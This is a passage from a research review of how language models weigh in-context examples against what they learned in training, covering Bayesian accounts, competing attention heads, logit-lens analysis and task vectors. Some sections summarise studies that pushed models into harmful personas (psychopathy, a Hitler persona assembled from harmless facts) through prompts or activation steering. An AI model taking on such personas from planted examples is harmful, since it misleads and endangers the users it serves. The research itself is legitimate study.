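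Kossen and colleagues found that progress with flipped labels levelled off in prompts of at most about 140 film reviews. In the curves that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, each new example adds less evidence than the one before, so progress could look flat over a few dozen examples and still continue over several hundred. Their result makes a permanent limit less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can give the flipped label most of the time and still be less certain than it would be with normal labels.

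A plateau can also occur without any conflict with training. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Gemma 2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks with correct labels. With in-context learning, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% when 30 examples were available and 64.2% when there were about 150, although its prompts never held more than 100. With fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, the average rose from 62.6% to 72.6% over the same increase. In-context learning did very badly when they flipped the labels of one of these tasks, Navigate, which asks whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. Because adding examples can stop helping even when nothing contradicts the prior, the gap between the flipped and normal curves is better evidence of a lasting influence of training than the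 plateau in the flipped curve.

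## The view that the model weighs examples against prior belief

In the third account, in-context learning approximates Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a prior belief given new evidence. This would explain why flipped examples change a model's answers gradually.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, showed how ordinary training could produce a model that weighs examples against prior belief. A document usually keeps to one subject and one form. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the kind of document from the words so far. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. Lines in a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German" are evidence about the concept, and a model that has inferred it can complete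 "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

No real biography jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, so a prompt is improbable text under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed. They assumed that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process in which an unseen state changes from word to word and determines which words are likely. They also assumed that the language model has learned the mixture of concepts perfectly. Under these assumptions, the model's top answer is the best possible one if there are enough examples and each example's evidence for the right concept over every rival outweighs the distortion caused by the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples help because every word can add evidence.

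The proof also requires that training gave the right concept a probability above zero. Even if that probability was small, enough examples would make the flipped rule win. If it was zero, no number of examples could do so, and the Bayesian account would agree with the selection account.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that a model considers only two rules, the normal one (N) and the flipped one (F). For examples with inputs *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, Bayes' rule gives

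P(F | examples) / P(N | examples) = [P(F) / P(N)] × ∏ [P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, F) / P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, N)],

where ∏ means the product over all the examples. This assumes that the labels are independent of one another given the rule, and that the inputs alone favour neither rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the log-likelihood ratios.

Like the margin, log-odds are in nats, and zero is a tie.

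Suppose training favours the normal rule by 20 to 1, so the prior log-odds of the flipped rule are −3.0. Suppose also that the model would give each flipped label a probability of 0.6 under the flipped rule and 0.4 under the normal one. Each example is then 1.5 times as likely under the flipped rule, which adds 0.405 nats to that rule's log-odds. After seven examples the total added is 2.8 nats, and the normal rule is still more probable. The eighth brings the total to 3.2, which makes the flipped rule more probable. The probability of the flipped rule is 5% with no examples, 20% after four, 56% after eight and 97% after sixteen. Plotted against the number of examples, this probability forms an S-shaped curve, even though every example adds the same amount of evidence.

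In this calculation, weak examples are a bigger obstacle than a strong prior. Raising the prior from 20 to 1 to 400 to 1 would only increase the number of examples needed from 8 to 15. But if each example were just 1.1 times as likely under the flipped rule as under the learned one, overturning the 20 to 1 prior would take 32 examples.

### Examples and steering on one scale

Bigelow and colleagues used this sum to predict the behaviour of real models, and they added activation steering to it. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. They made the vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind. In their account, examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior, so both move the same quantity:

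log-odds = *b* + *am* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, *m* is the strength of the steering and *N* is the number of examples. The constants *a* and *γ* set how much steering and examples count. The last constant, *α*, is the discount on later examples, and it is zero if every example counts in full. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model's answer should switch:

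*N*\* = [−(*b* + *am*) / *γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

The discount makes a large difference when each example is weak. The table applies the formula to the prior of 20 to 1, without steering.

| How much likelier the first example is under the flipped rule | Examples needed, no discount | Examples needed, *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 2 | 2 |
| 3 times | 3 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 8 | 55 |
| 1.1 times | 32 | 988 |

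Steering that added one nat to the prior would lower the 55 to 25.

The main experiments used five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the answer that fitted the persona, followed by a new question. Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 prompt lengths with 29 steering strengths, averaged over 100 prompts for each combination, and fitted the four constants separately for each persona. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted switching points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. For flipped sentiment labels, the correlation with the model's probabilities was 0.96.

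These correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data came from the same task at other steering strengths, so the formula had to interpolate on a smooth surface mostly covered by the data it was fitted to, rather than predict results for a new task. Bigelow and colleagues also added the discount because earlier studies had found that the benefit of examples follows a power law, not because it follows from Bayes' rule.

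They also acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than single prompts. This matters because the average could follow an S-shaped curve even if the model switched abruptly in every prompt, for example after 5 examples in one and 20 in another.

### Separating the prior from the evidence

A curve that rises late could reflect a strong prior or weak examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that can tell the two apart. For two competing tasks, the probability of the next example after *n* examples of the first task is

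(*ρ*₁*P*₁^(*Kn*+1) + *ρ*₂*P*₂^(*Kn*+1)) / (*ρ*₁*P*₁^(*Kn*) + *ρ*₂*P*₂^(*Kn*)).

The priors of the two tasks are *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the first and second tasks assign to an example of the first task. *K* measures how much the model learns from each example. The result is an average of *P*₁ and *P*₂ that moves towards *P*₁ as evidence accumulates. With the numbers from the worked example and *K* = 1, the probability of a flipped label starts at 41%, passes 50% with the eighth example and never exceeds 60%.

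Arora and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on synthetic text of the kind Xie and colleagues designed, and compared their Bayesian formula with three that don't come from Bayes' rule. When they fitted all four to the complete curves, the Bayesian formula did slightly worse than the others. When they used only the first 5% of each curve to predict the rest, it did best, with a typical error of 4.9% of the average probability, against 6.2% for the runner-up, a power law. The five concepts in the synthetic text were equally common, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. This is better evidence than a close fit alone, because the researchers could check the priors against the known frequencies of the concepts in the training data.

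They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from examples.

### A persona from six facts

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) applied the formula from Bigelow and colleagues to a case with no flipped labels. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life that didn't name him, for example that he was born in Austria near the German border. They then asked the model for its own name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. The share of answers that matched Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% at about six facts and close to 100% by fifteen. The model's answers to unrelated questions changed too. Its score for how well its values matched those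 of a normal assistant fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a similar switch in Gemma 2 27B, which took on harmful personas in 93% of answers after being given 32 facts.

The failures also fit the theory. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced almost no change of persona, even with 90 entries. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a persona has to be common and coherent in the training text before facts can select it, much as Xie and colleagues require the concept to have some prior probability. But Berczi and colleagues reached this explanation after seeing the results, and had no separate measure of how common each persona was.

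Another of their experiments is harder to explain with a single sum. They mixed facts about Hitler, placed inside special tags, with an equal number of untagged answers that an AI assistant would give. The model took on the Hitler persona when the new question had tags and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. One log-odds value for the whole prompt can't produce both behaviors. The model must keep at least two values, or treat "Hitler when tagged, assistant otherwise" as a single concept.

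It's also unclear what the model believes in these experiments. When a reader repeated the test with fifteen facts, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes remarked that the user seemed to be building a profile of somebody. Berczi and colleagues replied that persona switching through a prompt is "largely role-play". That is consistent with Xie and colleagues' theory, in which the model infers only what kind of text it should continue. But a model can work out which character a prompt calls for without changing its view of any fact, so the result is limited evidence about what happens when examples conflict with a model's knowledge.

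### One bad example

If evidence adds up, one bad example among many good ones should do little harm. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this with two tasks that models can't do without examples. In one, the model has to infer from lines such as "8 ? 6 = 14" whether the question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. In the other, made-up words stand for colours and objects. The prompts had four, six or eight examples, and the researchers changed one of them to follow a different rule.

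This lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The drop persisted with eight examples, seven of them correct. If each example favoured its own operator by only 3 to 1, seven examples against one would give odds of 729 to 1 for the majority operator, and a Bayesian learner would almost never choose the other.

On the arithmetic task, when the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the minority rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would match that rule at most about 50% of the time, so the errors were not random.

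Jiao and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so on this view the model should have answered by the majority rule. This holds even if the model allowed for the operator to change from line to line and so gave the minority rule some probability, perhaps one in six.

The size of the loss also depended on where the bad example was in the prompt. Jiao and colleagues looked for attention heads that concentrate on particular positions and whose output changes a lot when the example there is wrong. Disabling eight such heads in Llama-3.2-3B improved its accuracy on the corrupted prompts by a relative 11%, while disabling eight random heads made it slightly worse. In Qwen3-4B, the improvement never exceeded 2%, so these heads probably explain only part of the problem.

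The experiment tests only half of the Bayesian account. It shows how models combine examples but not how they weigh them against a prior, because nothing in training favours one of the operators here over another.

### Whether order refutes the account

A strict Bayesian learner adds up the evidence from independent examples, so their order doesn't change its answer. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a formal test. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips. It can predict the next flip directly, or first make up 25 more flips and then predict. The invented flips contain no new information, so on average the two predictions should agree. This is called the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner must have it when order carries no information.

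Most of the models, which included Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT, roughly passed when they generated 25 flips but failed more often with 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They allowed for occasional slips by relying mainly on short sequences, since slips add up over long ones. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

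Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but argue that the useful question is how much worse this makes their predictions. They proved that the average loss from using a single order of the examples equals the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many orders, plus the extra loss from relying on one order. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was only 0.020 bits higher than that of ideal Bayesian predictions, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. (A fair coin flip carries one bit.) The order effect disappeared in small transformers that the researchers trained without any information about position, so it seems to come from how a transformer represents position.

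This is a good reply to Falck and colleagues, but a weaker one to Jiao and colleagues. After 256 flips, the observed frequency of heads gives nearly the same prediction as Bayes' rule, so a small error there is little evidence of which method a model uses. The two methods differ more in short prompts, where the models were closer to Bayes' rule than to raw frequencies. But none of these coin tests contained a misleading example, and a low average error is compatible with large errors on unusual prompts. Order effects also appeared in the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on their synthetic text, so these effects can arise even when the training data are built from hidden concepts.

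### Whether a plateau refutes it

Kossen and colleagues found that models stayed less certain with flipped labels than with normal ones, even in the longest prompts. Under the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, this gap would shrink toward zero as examples accumulate, because the probability approaches 100% whatever the prior.

The formula from Arora and colleagues can account for the plateau, because its probability levels off at *P*₁, the probability that the task itself gives to its examples. A model might become certain that the labels are flipped and still apply the flipped rule less reliably than the normal one, because it has had less practice with it. The plateau would then be consistent with Bayes' rule, but this defence makes the account less attractive. Training would influence the answer through the model's skill at the task as well as through its prior, and no number of examples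 in the prompt could outweigh the effect of skill.

### Unequal weights

The sum also requires a model to count every example equally. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, they did about as well as guessing. Their answers depended mostly on the last few letters, slightly on the first and very little on the middle. When the models could reason in writing before answering, they weighted the letters nearly equally.

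Other coin-flip studies differ on what causes models' errors. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute the errors to poorly calibrated priors and think models update on new flips broadly as they should. But in *BayesBench* (2026), which showed models up to 100 flips, smaller models often stayed too close to 50% while larger ones became too confident. A bad prior should matter less as flips accumulate, so overconfidence late in the sequence points to a fault in the updating.

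Defenders can reply that favouring recent evidence is sensible when the rule might change, as it often does in real text. But this defence doesn't apply to the letter task, where the models were instructed to count every letter. Given this and the results on bad examples, the simplest version of the account, in which each example adds a fixed amount regardless of its position, seems clearly wrong for direct answers. A version with different weights for different positions could still be right, but it could also fit almost any result unless researchers measured the weights in one experiment and used them to predict another.

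*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a single number can describe a model's belief. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of 50%. After one more head, an ideal observer with no initial preference would move to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. A belief about a coin therefore needs a second number for the amount of evidence that supports it. Li and colleagues measured this amount by how far new tosses moved a model's estimate. Across nine models, a list of 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, while a summary of the same counts had the weight of 9 to 151.

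They also used steering to give models the same estimate that a list of tosses would have produced. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid the effect, whereas a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. This suggests that steering can give a model an answer without the weight of evidence that would normally support it. It also suggests that the equivalence Bigelow and colleagues draw between steering and examples won't hold for every kind of belief. It doesn't directly contradict them, because a choice between two fixed personas needs only one number.

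When Li and colleagues had the models write out the counts first, the 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form, close to the correct value. Written reasoning therefore seems to supply much of the counting that direct answers lack. But when Jiao and colleagues told their models to think step by step, one bad example still misled the models.

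## The view that separate parts of the network compete

The Bayesian account describes how evidence should change a model's answer, but it doesn't identify the parts of the network that produce that change. The fourth account starts with those parts. It holds that the answer in the prompt and the answer from training reach the last token by different routes, and that the model gives whichever answer these parts promote more strongly in total.

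Some version of this view must be true of any transformer, because every head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream. The claim worth testing is that a few identifiable heads favor the prompt's examples and a few others favor what the model has learned, so that changing one of them can change the model's answer.

### One head in the capitals task

Yu and colleagues paired countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland and London. Pythia-1.4b answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the memorized capital 43% of the time.

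To find the heads responsible, they took 100 prompts on which the model had followed the false statement and 100 on which it had given the memorized capital. They measured how much each head adds directly to the logits of the two cities and took the difference. Some heads consistently added more to the logit of the memorized city, and others to that of the city in the prompt. The researchers called these memory heads and in-context heads. They then multiplied the value vectors of a single head by a constant tuned on the same 200 prompts.

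A memory head in layer 15 had the largest effect. Multiplying its values by −0.7 raised in-context answers from 26% to 86% and cut memorized answers from 43% to 4%. The negative multiplier reversed the head's contribution rather than just removing it. Pushing the model towards its memory was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised memorized answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough to restore a fact that MLP layers store.

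Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a similar asymmetry when they steered three models of one to two billion parameters. Making a model copy from the prompt took a tenth of the steering strength needed to restore the memorized answer. Restoring it also worked only when they steered at the tokens of the false answer. But at its best, steering restored the memorized answer in about three quarters of cases and induced copying in only about half.

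The layer-15 head doesn't seem to be a general switch between truth and falsehood. When Yu and colleagues decomposed its weights, many of the words most closely tied to it were geographical. They then tried the same head and constant on CounterFact, a collection of false statements on many subjects, such as that Google developed the Apple A5 chip. Both in-context and memorized answers became rarer, and more outputs were neither.

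Even the name "memory head" may go beyond the evidence. The method measures only the difference between two logits, so a head that raises Warsaw's logit gets the same score as a head that lowers London's. The geographical words don't show which of these the head does, because the decomposition leaves the sign of each group of words arbitrary. If the head normally lowers London's logit, reversing it would raise that logit, which would also produce the 86%.

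### Heads that lower the false word

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked at the two logits separately. They built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model gave the false word the higher logit on 96% of the prompts.

The early layers contributed almost nothing to the false word's lead. In the later layers, attention contributed more than the MLP layers did. Several heads attended to "Google" and raised its logit, as induction heads would. (An induction head finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what followed it.)

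Two heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), supplied about 70% of the total push towards the fact. They also attended mainly to "Google", rather than attending to "iPhone" and fetching "Apple" as one would expect. They favoured the fact by lowering the logit of "Google", and did little to raise the logit of "Apple".

Suppose "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" a logit of 13. A head that lowers the logit of "Google" by 3 puts "Apple" ahead by 1, although the network recalls "Apple" no more strongly than before.

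Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five. Factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised them from 30% to 50%.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained what L10H7 does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers tested this explanation by removing everything the head does except suppress words that the model was about to copy. On ordinary web text, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

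This makes the head useful for general prediction, because models tend to repeat words too readily. It also makes "factual head" a doubtful name, because the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the copied word is true.

### What two replications found

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work in 2025, and both reproduced the main results for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) also strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2. The model mostly kept giving the false word, so the effect depends on which heads one changes.

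Campregher and colleagues then tested whether the heads suppress false statements in particular or copying in general. They replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so the prompt said that Apple developed the iPhone and the model only had to repeat it. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should not reduce accuracy. But GPT-2's correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at the higher setting, often answering with words such as "the".

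This is strong evidence for general copy suppression. A tenfold increase in attention is far outside normal operation and could cause other kinds of damage, but the analysis by McDougall and colleagues supports the same conclusion for the head at its normal strength.

Both groups also found problems with the prompts. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, report that GPT-2 had learned the right answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original researchers meant to include only facts the model had learned. The main results held on a corrected set of prompts.

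A more serious problem is that many product names contain the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator", which hints at the answer. Campregher and colleagues found such hints in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. When they multiplied the two heads' normal attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts with a hint but only 23% of those without. Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 was therefore probably copying from another part of the prompt. Pythia-6.9B depended less on hints. On prompts without them, strengthening its heads raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

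The prompt's wording mattered as much as the heads. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table gives the results for GPT-2 small as shares of all prompts.

| Prompt and model | True answer | False word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence, unchanged model | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence, two heads strengthened | 45% | 52% | 3% |
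| Question, unchanged model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question, two heads strengthened | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Asking a question raised the true answer slightly more than strengthening the heads did, though the two sets of prompts are only partly the same. Suppression is also a limited way to restore facts. In the last row, strengthening the heads almost eliminated the false word, but the true answer gained only 14 points, and most of the rest went to other words.

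Dotsinski and colleagues had much less success with Llama 3.1 8B. They found one head that strongly promoted the false word, while the push towards the fact was spread over many heads. Factual answers started at 15% and stayed at or below 22% whether they switched off that head or strengthened the two heads that most promoted the fact. Newer models may spread these effects over more heads, or the logit lens may miss the important ones. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that the lens's ranking of heads matches those of trained alternatives less closely as models grow, but that the lens still identifies the strongest heads. A failure of the lens is therefore unlikely to fully explain the result.

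### What a result about a head establishes

These experiments show that changing certain heads changes the answer to a certain kind of prompt, but not that the heads have the same effect on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when the answer was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a study that averaged over all subjects would have missed this head.

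Attention heads also don't divide cleanly into memory heads and context heads. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that highly influential heads contribute to both answers at once, whereas *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes the two types as possibly exclusive groups.

Copy suppression also helps explain why ablation can understate a head's importance. When McDougall and colleagues disabled three heads that GPT-2 small uses to copy a name into a sentence, later heads compensated. The two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress.

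### Flipped labels, layer by layer

The prompts so far each contained a single false statement. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) instead gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 mislabeled demonstrations, using 14 text-classification datasets. They flipped the labels when a dataset had two and rotated them when it had more. They then used the logit lens to read a provisional answer after every layer.

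In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations had correct or flipped labels. After a certain depth, which Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but began to fall with flipped ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

If the later layers bring in the flipped rule, removing them should improve accuracy against the true labels. The researchers set the output of the late layers to zero, then did the same with only the attention heads or only the MLP layers. The table gives average accuracy against the true labels, adjusted for each model's general preference for some labels.

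| Model | Correct labels, full model | Flipped labels, full model | Flipped, no late layers | Flipped, no late heads | Flipped, no late MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing just the late attention heads helped as much as removing the whole late layers, which suggests that attention brings in the flipped rule. But the benefit was small in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy. Standard errors were about 1.5 points, so only the GPT-J result is clear. Even in GPT-J, accuracy without the late layers was still 16 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones, so more than half of the drop in accuracy arose in earlier layers or in some other way.

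Halawi and colleagues next looked for the heads responsible. They expected to find "false induction heads", which would attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query and raise the probability of those labels. To find them, they used a toy task in which every vegetable, for example, had the label "sport". When the query was "beet", a false induction head would attend to "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic". They scored each head in GPT-J by its attention to the labels of examples in the query's class minus its attention to other labels, and picked the top five.

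On the toy task, these five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than the logit of the right one, while the average difference for random sets of five heads was about zero. Setting the five heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and flipped demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct.

It's impressive that heads chosen on a toy task about vegetables and sports also matter for film reviews and news topics, but the result is less uniform than the average suggests. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the same heads closed just 15% of the gap, and on two of the datasets it widened the gap. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also found other groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations, so the five heads are probably not the whole mechanism.

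Another experiment by Halawi and colleagues helps explain what the middle layers contain. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film-review task and again gave the model the wrong assignment. Stopping early was then no more accurate than guessing. So with the original words, the early answer came from their normal meaning, which the network could use before it had taken in the flipped rule. This fits well with the idea of two routes, in which word meaning takes effect before the demonstrations do.

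### When every example has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a different kind of misleading prompt. The task was to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". All eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", and the query described a dog. Six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

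A model that answers "cat" here may have learned from the examples that the answer is always "cat". Liu accepts that a Bayesian learner might conclude this, but also claims that the network first computes the right answer and then overrides it.

In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, even though every example was labeled "cat". By layer 14, accuracy had dropped to zero. With balanced labels, accuracy was also close to 100% in the middle layers but ended at 49%.

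That last figure calls for caution because Liu scored only queries about dogs. If the lens simply favours "dog" over "cat" at layers 9 to 11 of this model, its reading will match the right answer every time, whatever the description. Liu replies that both conditions use the same lens and target word. This makes the difference between the conditions meaningful, but it doesn't show that the reading of nearly 100% in both conditions reflects the description. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would test this directly.

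Liu's patching experiment doesn't rely on the lens. Liu ran Pythia-1B on a prompt with balanced labels and copied the attention output at the last token into a run with the same query but all "cat" labels. Doing this at three of the 16 layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the balanced prompt. On average, patching these layers recovered 98.4% of the difference between the two prompts, while other sets of three layers recovered 18%, so the effect is concentrated in a few places. Patching four of the model's 128 heads recovered 88%.

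Attention at those layers therefore carries the information that separates the two prompts. But patching brings in activations from a run that already favoured "dog", so it can't show that the answer was still present in the run that favoured "cat". Zeroing the two heads with the largest direct effect in favour of "cat" didn't reduce the error, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels. Liu concludes that the network has several routes to the same mistake.

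### Nonsense labels

Liu also labeled the demonstrations with a mixture of the nonsense words foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. The models had no single repeated label to copy, and the labels gave no information about dogs or cats. Four models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words, and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu infers that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers, which suppresses the sensible one.

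The models clearly shifted towards the demonstrated labels. But the 0.2% is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks, because in a related test with four animal labels, the models gave the right word a probability of 0.2% or less without any demonstrations. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that a one-word animal name should come next, so the model spreads its probability over many continuations. It may still give "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

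The four-label test also allows a fairer comparison. When the demonstrations used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", the probability of "dog" was lower than with all four labels in the prompt:

| Model | "Dog" among the labels | "Dog" never shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 33% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 41% |

Leaving a label out of the demonstrations clearly makes it less likely. But a model that gives 41% to a word never shown as a label isn't restricting its answers to the demonstrated labels. In the two larger models, the meaning of the descriptions still strongly influenced the answer.

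### Whether the model still "believes" the right answer

Halawi and colleagues started with the conjecture that a model given false demonstrations knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. A right answer at a middle layer seems to support this conjecture but could mean something much weaker.

Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found three quantities that a simple classifier could read from a small transformer's activations, but removing two of them had almost no effect on performance. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that a model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8. Changing the estimate at that layer had no effect, but the same change in the second half of the network had a large effect.

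Halawi and colleagues argue that the logit lens is a stricter test than a trained classifier, because it reads the activations in the format that the model uses for its output. This is a fair point, but the model's use of that format at the last layer doesn't mean that earlier layers use a provisional reading as an answer.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The experiments with misleading labels mostly test accuracy, which for GPT-J was only 48% without the late layers. They don't test whether the middle-layer answer is consistent with the model's other answers, or whether the model uses it for anything else. One way to test use would be to have the model label a review by the flipped rule and then say whether it would recommend the film. A recommendation that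 matched the review's real sentiment would be better evidence that the model had kept track of that sentiment.

An answer read from a middle layer may reflect only part of the network's calculation. If some layers add the effect of word meaning and later ones add the effect of the demonstrations, a reading taken between them will show the prior, and the final output will show the sum. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would compute the right answer and then discard it. But Bayes' rule in logarithmic form adds the prior to the evidence, so a network that added the prior first would produce this pattern. The layer-by-layer results are therefore compatible with the Bayesian account, and competing heads could be how a network weighs examples against what it learned in training.

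## What task vectors and function vectors carry

If attention heads carry the effect of the demonstrations to the last token, it should be possible to extract what they carry and use it in a prompt without demonstrations. Two groups did this independently in 2023 and found that a single vector can make a model do a task it would otherwise need examples for. Such a vector could contain a rule the model has just learned, or only point to one it already had.

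### One hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They wanted a vector that depends on the examples but not on the query, so they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum". They saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer and called this the task vector. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow, in the same layer, with the task vector.

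Their proposal is that in-context learning has two stages:

θ = A(demonstrations), answer = f(query; θ).

The earlier layers, A, compress the demonstrations into a vector, θ, and the later layers, f, apply it to the query. On 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, task vectors kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With neither examples nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

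Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors that conflicted with the examples in a prompt. In one test, the examples called for the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts that called for the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time. The method gave the vector an advantage, because inserting it erased whatever information the arrow token had already collected from the examples. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but mostly they didn't use them. The model also knew both tasks already, so neither the vector nor the examples had to override a prior.

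### A few attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this information. For antonyms, their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts such as "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, big →". For each head *h*, average its output at the last token. Call this average *ā*ₕ.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, big →", so that the examples no longer show the task.
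3. Run the shuffled prompt with head *h*'s output replaced by *ā*ₕ, and measure the gain in the right answer:

   effect of *h* = P(small | shuffled prompt, with *ā*ₕ) − P(small | shuffled prompt).

4. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs for the task, *v* = Σ *ā*ₕ.

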